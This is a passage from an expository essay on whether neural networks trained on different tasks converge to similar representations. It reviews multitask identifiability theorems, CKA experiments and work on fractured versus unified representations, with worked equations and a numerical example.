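Nobody appears to have repeated the city experiment independently, but two other groups have varied training tasks in controlled settings. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Vu and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers on identical pictures with different labels. In the pair with the least overlap, one network learned shapes and the other digits. Other pairs had one attribute in common, and in the last pair both networks learned shape, digit and colour. CKA rose with the overlap. Different images can't explain the rise, but the networks also learned more attributes as the overlap grew, so the design doesn't show whether networks with no common task would converge. The 2026 version, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, adds large language models and reports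 the association more cautiously, as holding "across many of our settings".

*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer parallel. Its transformers learned properties of permutations (orderings of a list of numbers), such as the number of descents, or places where the next number is smaller. When each model learned one property, pairs of models had a mean CKA of 0.14 if their properties were mathematically related and 0.09 otherwise. In a separate experiment, models trained on non-overlapping sets of four properties averaged between 0.27 and 0.36.

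The direction agrees with Park's result, but the CKA scores are far lower. Increasing the number of related properties between the two sets did not consistently raise CKA. Meng and colleagues kept the number of training steps constant, so the networks trained less on each property as the number of properties grew, and weaker learning may have lowered the scores. The tasks also provide much less information about their world. The distances between cities determine the shape of their map, whereas many permutations have the same number of descents.

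## When a set of tasks determines the representation

The contrast between cities and permutations suggests that the important property of a set of tasks is how much of the underlying world their answers determine. In *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) proved that if a system answers enough sufficiently varied questions correctly, its internal state must contain an estimate of the latent variables. These are the hidden quantities that generate both the observations and the correct answers, such as the cities' coordinates.

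### How a probability fixes a distance

Suppose the state of the world is a list of $D$ numbers, $x^*$, which the system never receives directly. At each of $t$ time steps, random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts every number, and a fixed function then scrambles the result into an observation. The scrambling can be severe, as long as no two inputs produce the same observation. The system must then answer many yes-or-no questions at once, each of the form

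$$c_i^{\mathsf T}x^*>b_i,$$

where $c_i$ is a direction of length one and $b_i$ a threshold. With two latent variables, each question draws a straight line across a plane, and the answer depends on which side $x^*$ lies.

The theorem covers systems that give the correct probability of a yes, given the observations and no prior information about $x^*$. The best estimate of $x^*$ is $\mu$, the average of the noisy readings with the scrambling undone, and its error in any direction has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt t$. If $\mu$ lies a distance $k_i$ on the yes side of the boundary, the correct probability is

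$$p_i=\Phi\!\left(\frac{k_i\sqrt t}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The relation also works backwards, so the probability reveals the distance, and each answer yields one linear equation, $c_i^{\mathsf T}\mu=k_i+b_i$. Write the directions as the rows of a matrix $C$. If they span the space, the equations have a single solution:

$$\mu=(C^{\mathsf T}C)^{-1}C^{\mathsf T}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt t}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)+b\right).$$

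The system computes its probabilities $p$ from its internal state, so the state must contain enough information to recover $\mu$, whatever the system's architecture. Spanning the space takes at least $D$ questions, but not every set of $D$ questions spans it.

Take $D=2$ and $\sigma/\sqrt t=0.1$, and let the observations average out at $\mu=(0.1,\,0)$.

| Question | Correct probability of yes | What the answer fixes |
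|---|---|---|
| Is $x_1>0$? | 0.84 | $x_1\approx 0.1$ |
| Is $x_1>0.2$? | 0.16 | $x_1\approx 0.1$ |
| Is $x_2>0$? | 0.50 | $x_2=0$ |
| Is $x_1+x_2>0$? | 0.76 | $x_1+x_2\approx 0.1$ |

Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.84)$ is about 1, the first answer places the estimate at $x_1=0.1$, but $x_2$ could still be anything. The question about 0.2 gives the same value of $x_1$, and asking about more thresholds on $x_1$ still wouldn't determine $x_2$. A single question about $x_2$ would, and so would the slanted question in the last row, combined with the first.

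The theorem also applies to networks that share no tasks. Suppose one network answers whether $x_1>0$ and whether $x_2>0$, while another answers whether $x_1+x_2>0$ and whether $x_1-x_2>0$. Both must still encode the point $(0.1,\,0)$. This supplies the premise missing from the set-theoretic argument. But if each network's questions span only part of the space, the theorem guarantees agreement only in the directions that both parts contain. A network with only colour tasks and one with only shape tasks may share no direction.

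Vafidis and colleagues point out that richer tasks allow a more detailed account of the world, so the number of latent variables, $D$, may grow with the number of tasks. A broader model's tasks may therefore not be enough to determine all of its latent variables.

### Testing the count, and the role of noise

Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which update an internal state as each observation arrives, and small transformers based on GPT-2. To check whether a network had encoded the latent variables, they froze it, fitted a linear readout of $x^*$ on three of the plane's four quadrants, and tested the readout on the fourth. The network itself had trained on all four. In recurrent networks with $D=2$, the median $r^2$ (the share of variation that the readout predicts) was 0.96 in the fourth quadrant, compared with 0.97 when the readout was fitted on all four. Noise limits $r^2$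 to about 0.976 in this setting, so the networks came close to the best possible result.

In experiments that varied both the number of latent variables, $D$, and the number of tasks, the readout did badly with fewer than $D$ tasks and improved once there were at least $D$. In recurrent networks, the improvement was abrupt when $D$ was small and more gradual when $D$ was large. Transformers did almost perfectly as soon as the number of tasks reached $D$. For higher $D$, the task boundaries were chosen at random, and $D$ random directions practically always span the space. The results therefore confirm how many tasks are required, but they don't separate the effect of the number of tasks from the effect of their variety. Training a network on many parallel boundaries would do that.

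The theorem depends on the noise because without it every correct probability is 0 or 1, which shows which side of the boundary a point is on but not how far away it is. Recurrent networks trained without noise didn't develop the two-dimensional sheet of stable states that networks trained with noise used to store their estimate. Stronger noise during training made the latent variables easier to read out in new regions, even though the networks answered fewer questions correctly. With extra noise, three tasks could do as well as twelve, which is another reason not to measure how constrained the representation is by the number of tasks.

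### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem requires correct probabilities, but many good classifiers only get the labels right. The estimate is especially sensitive to errors in near-certain probabilities. In the worked example, raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the estimate by 0.0025, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 moves it by 0.027. Vafidis and colleagues extend the result to imperfect systems whose errors are independent and average zero. For these systems, the error in the recovered estimate shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. If a network is overconfident on every question, its errors aren't independent, so extra tasks may not correct them.

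Training may also fail to reach the solution the theory describes. In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026), networks with a specially designed bottleneck developed the predicted code for the latent variables when they solved all their tasks perfectly. Three of five networks reached perfect performance with 20 tasks, and two of five did with 25. With fewer than 20, training did not reach optimal performance. Adding tasks can therefore strengthen the guarantee for networks that solve them all without making training more likely to produce such networks.

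The proof also assumes that the boundaries are straight in the latent variables, though they may be curved in the observations. It extends to smoothly curved boundaries if the noise is much smaller than the boundary's reach, a distance that shrinks as the boundary bends more sharply. When Vafidis and colleagues alternated between straight boundaries and curves of the form $x_1x_2=\gamma$ in one experiment, the median $r^2$ in unseen quadrants was still 0.94.

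The theorem also requires the network to answer all its questions about the same input. When Vafidis and colleagues instead cued a recurrent network to answer only one of two tasks, it kept a separate one-dimensional record for each task, and they could no longer recover both latent variables. Park's transformers also answer one named task at a time, yet their representations converge, so convergence doesn't require answering everything at once. The theorem doesn't explain Park's result, though, because the transformers don't meet this condition and most of the geometry tasks aren't straight-line boundaries.

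Vafidis and colleagues argue, based on their theorem, that the diversity and comprehensiveness of tasks are the key factor behind Platonic convergence. That claim goes further than their experiments, which compare each network with the true latent variables but do not compare the networks' kernels with one another.

### The same variables, but different similarities

If a linear readout can recover the latent variables from two networks, the networks may still disagree about which inputs are similar, as in the three-point example. The theorem shows where one such disagreement can come from. In the proof, the internal state has one number per task, the value that a sigmoid function (an S-shaped curve) turns into a probability. This value is roughly proportional to the signed distance from the task's boundary. The squared distance between the states for two estimates $\mu$ and $\mu'$ is therefore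 roughly proportional to

$$(\mu-\mu')^{\mathsf T}C^{\mathsf T}C\,(\mu-\mu').$$

With the first three questions in the table, $C^{\mathsf T}C$ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The redundant question about $x_1$ adds no information, but it stretches that axis by $\sqrt 2$ relative to the other. A network with two questions about $x_2$ and one about $x_1$ would stretch the $x_2$ axis instead.

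If the boundaries point in random directions and greatly outnumber the latent variables, $C^{\mathsf T}C$ approaches a multiple of the identity matrix and the stretching evens out. This is the basis for the theorem's further claim that the latent variables end up in orthogonal directions. Adding tasks does not even out the stretching if they favour one variable. When nine tenths of the tasks concern $x_1$ and the rest concern $x_2$, the two directions are orthogonal, but $x_1$ stays stretched by a factor of three relative to $x_2$ however many tasks there are.

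The trained networks are even less constrained, because their hidden layer feeds into a learned readout that can compensate for a stretch. Orthogonal directions appeared in the recurrent networks when tasks greatly outnumbered latent variables, and in transformers once there were as many tasks as variables. But orthogonal axes can still differ in length, so this finding doesn't establish equal kernels.

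Some scientific models support similar linear readouts even though their representations differ. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) compared networks that learn the properties of materials from the positions of their atoms. A transformer-based model had a CKA similarity below 0.4 with each of three models of another design, but linear readouts could recover geometric information from their representations about equally well.

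### What other theorems leave undetermined

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a related result that needs neither noise nor known latent variables. It covers models that score each possible output $y$ by the inner product of a representation $f(x)$ with a vector $g(y)$, then turn the scores into probabilities. Many classifiers and next-word predictors work this way. For any two outputs $y$ and $y'$,

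$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y'\mid x)}=\bigl(g(y)-g(y')\bigr)^{\mathsf T}f(x).$$

If two models assign identical probabilities, the right-hand sides must match for every pair of outputs. When the representation has $M$ numbers, $M$ independent pairs are enough to prove that one model's representation is an invertible linear transformation of the other's. Having $M$ independent pairs requires at least $M+1$ possible outputs. A next-word predictor with a vocabulary of tens of thousands has enough, but a classifier with 1,000 classes and a representation of 2,048 numbers does not.

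The independent pairs of outputs have the same role here as the spanning boundaries in the work of Vafidis and colleagues. But the result requires both models to produce the same probabilities for the same outputs, so it doesn't cover networks with different tasks. Nielsen and colleagues showed that it can also fail when the probabilities are only nearly identical.

Roeder and colleagues found that image models became more linearly similar with more data and more hidden units. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were more linearly similar than earlier ones. These results roughly agree with the theorem, although it doesn't strictly apply to models whose representations have different numbers of dimensions.

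*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) narrowed the remaining freedom further. It assumes infinitely many tasks, each with its own linear readout of the same true features. If the tasks vary enough, they again determine the representation up to an invertible linear map. To determine it more precisely, each task must depend on only some of the features, and training must force each readout to use no more features than its task needs. For every feature, there must also be tasks that leave it out but together cover all the others. If the features are colour, shape and size, tasks on each of the three possible pairs would meet this last condition, but it would fail if colour and shape always appeared in the same tasks.

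Under these conditions, each number in the learned representation corresponds to one true feature, up to order and scale. Lachapelle and colleagues tested a practical version on images of simple three-dimensional scenes, and it recovered the features even when they were strongly correlated. But the features can still be rescaled, and rescaling changed the nearest neighbour in the three-point example, so even this much stronger result does not guarantee a high neighbour score or a high CKA.

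Whether two networks have converged thus depends on which differences we ignore. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis until its proponents specify which differences those are. Ignoring every difference that an invertible linear map can remove may make agreement trivial, because such a map can usually match any two representations of the same size if they have at least as many dimensions as the sample has inputs. Requiring exactly equal distances is probably too strict for models of different designs. The multitask theorems mostly support agreement up to a linear map, whereas the published evidence for convergence mostly uses neighbours and CKA.

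### One skull, two networks

The theorem of Vafidis and colleagues constrains what a network's state contains, but not how the network computes it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows how different the computation can be by comparing two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input.

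One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones would have offspring. Kumar and colleagues converted it into a layered network, then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to copy its picture of a skull. The two pictures look identical. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth while leaving the rest of the skull intact. The trained network shows no symmetry until its output, and changing its weights distorts the whole picture.

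Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the same regularity separately in several places, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. The evolved network approaches the opposite ideal, which they call a unified factored representation.

A defender of the multitask hypothesis can reply that drawing one skull is a single narrow task, and that the hypothesis predicts divergence in such cases. The reply is reasonable if one counts independent answers, since the network outputs only three numbers per pixel. It fits less well with the claim that more data narrow the solutions in the same way as more tasks, because the training data here include every pixel and very different solutions remain. However, the comparison does not show how much two conventionally trained networks would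 differ, because one of these two evolved under human selection.

Kumar and colleagues suggest an experiment they did not run, which is to train one network to draw two skulls, then four, eight and eventually a vast number. The network might start to represent symmetry once for all of them, or it might only accumulate more fragments while its error falls. They worry that a network learning arithmetic and calculus together needs some arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is reliable, so it may build a second version just for calculus. If so, the order of tasks matters as well as their range. Learning tasks together does not always do harm, since models learned Park's crossing task only alongside another task.

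*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested the effect of task number in much smaller networks, training them on one to six logic gates in parallel and counting how many different explanations fitted each network's computation. The count fell as the number of gates rose to four, then didn't change significantly. A plateau is unsurprising, because two binary inputs have only four combinations. At most three gates can therefore have outputs that are linearly independent of each other and of a constant, and any other gate's output is a weighted sum of those three and a constant. The study counted possible explanations of individual networks, so it doesn't show that separately trained networks became more alike.

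Later work treats unified representations as something that training must actively favour. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes them as rare among the representations that solve a given problem. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), adding an autoencoder-based training objective produced more unified representations of Picbreeder images. It also greatly reduced the number of steps a transformer needed to generalise on modular division (the inverse of multiplication in arithmetic where numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock). The Picbreeder networks still had only one picture each to draw, so their representations can be made more unified without a broader set of output tasks.
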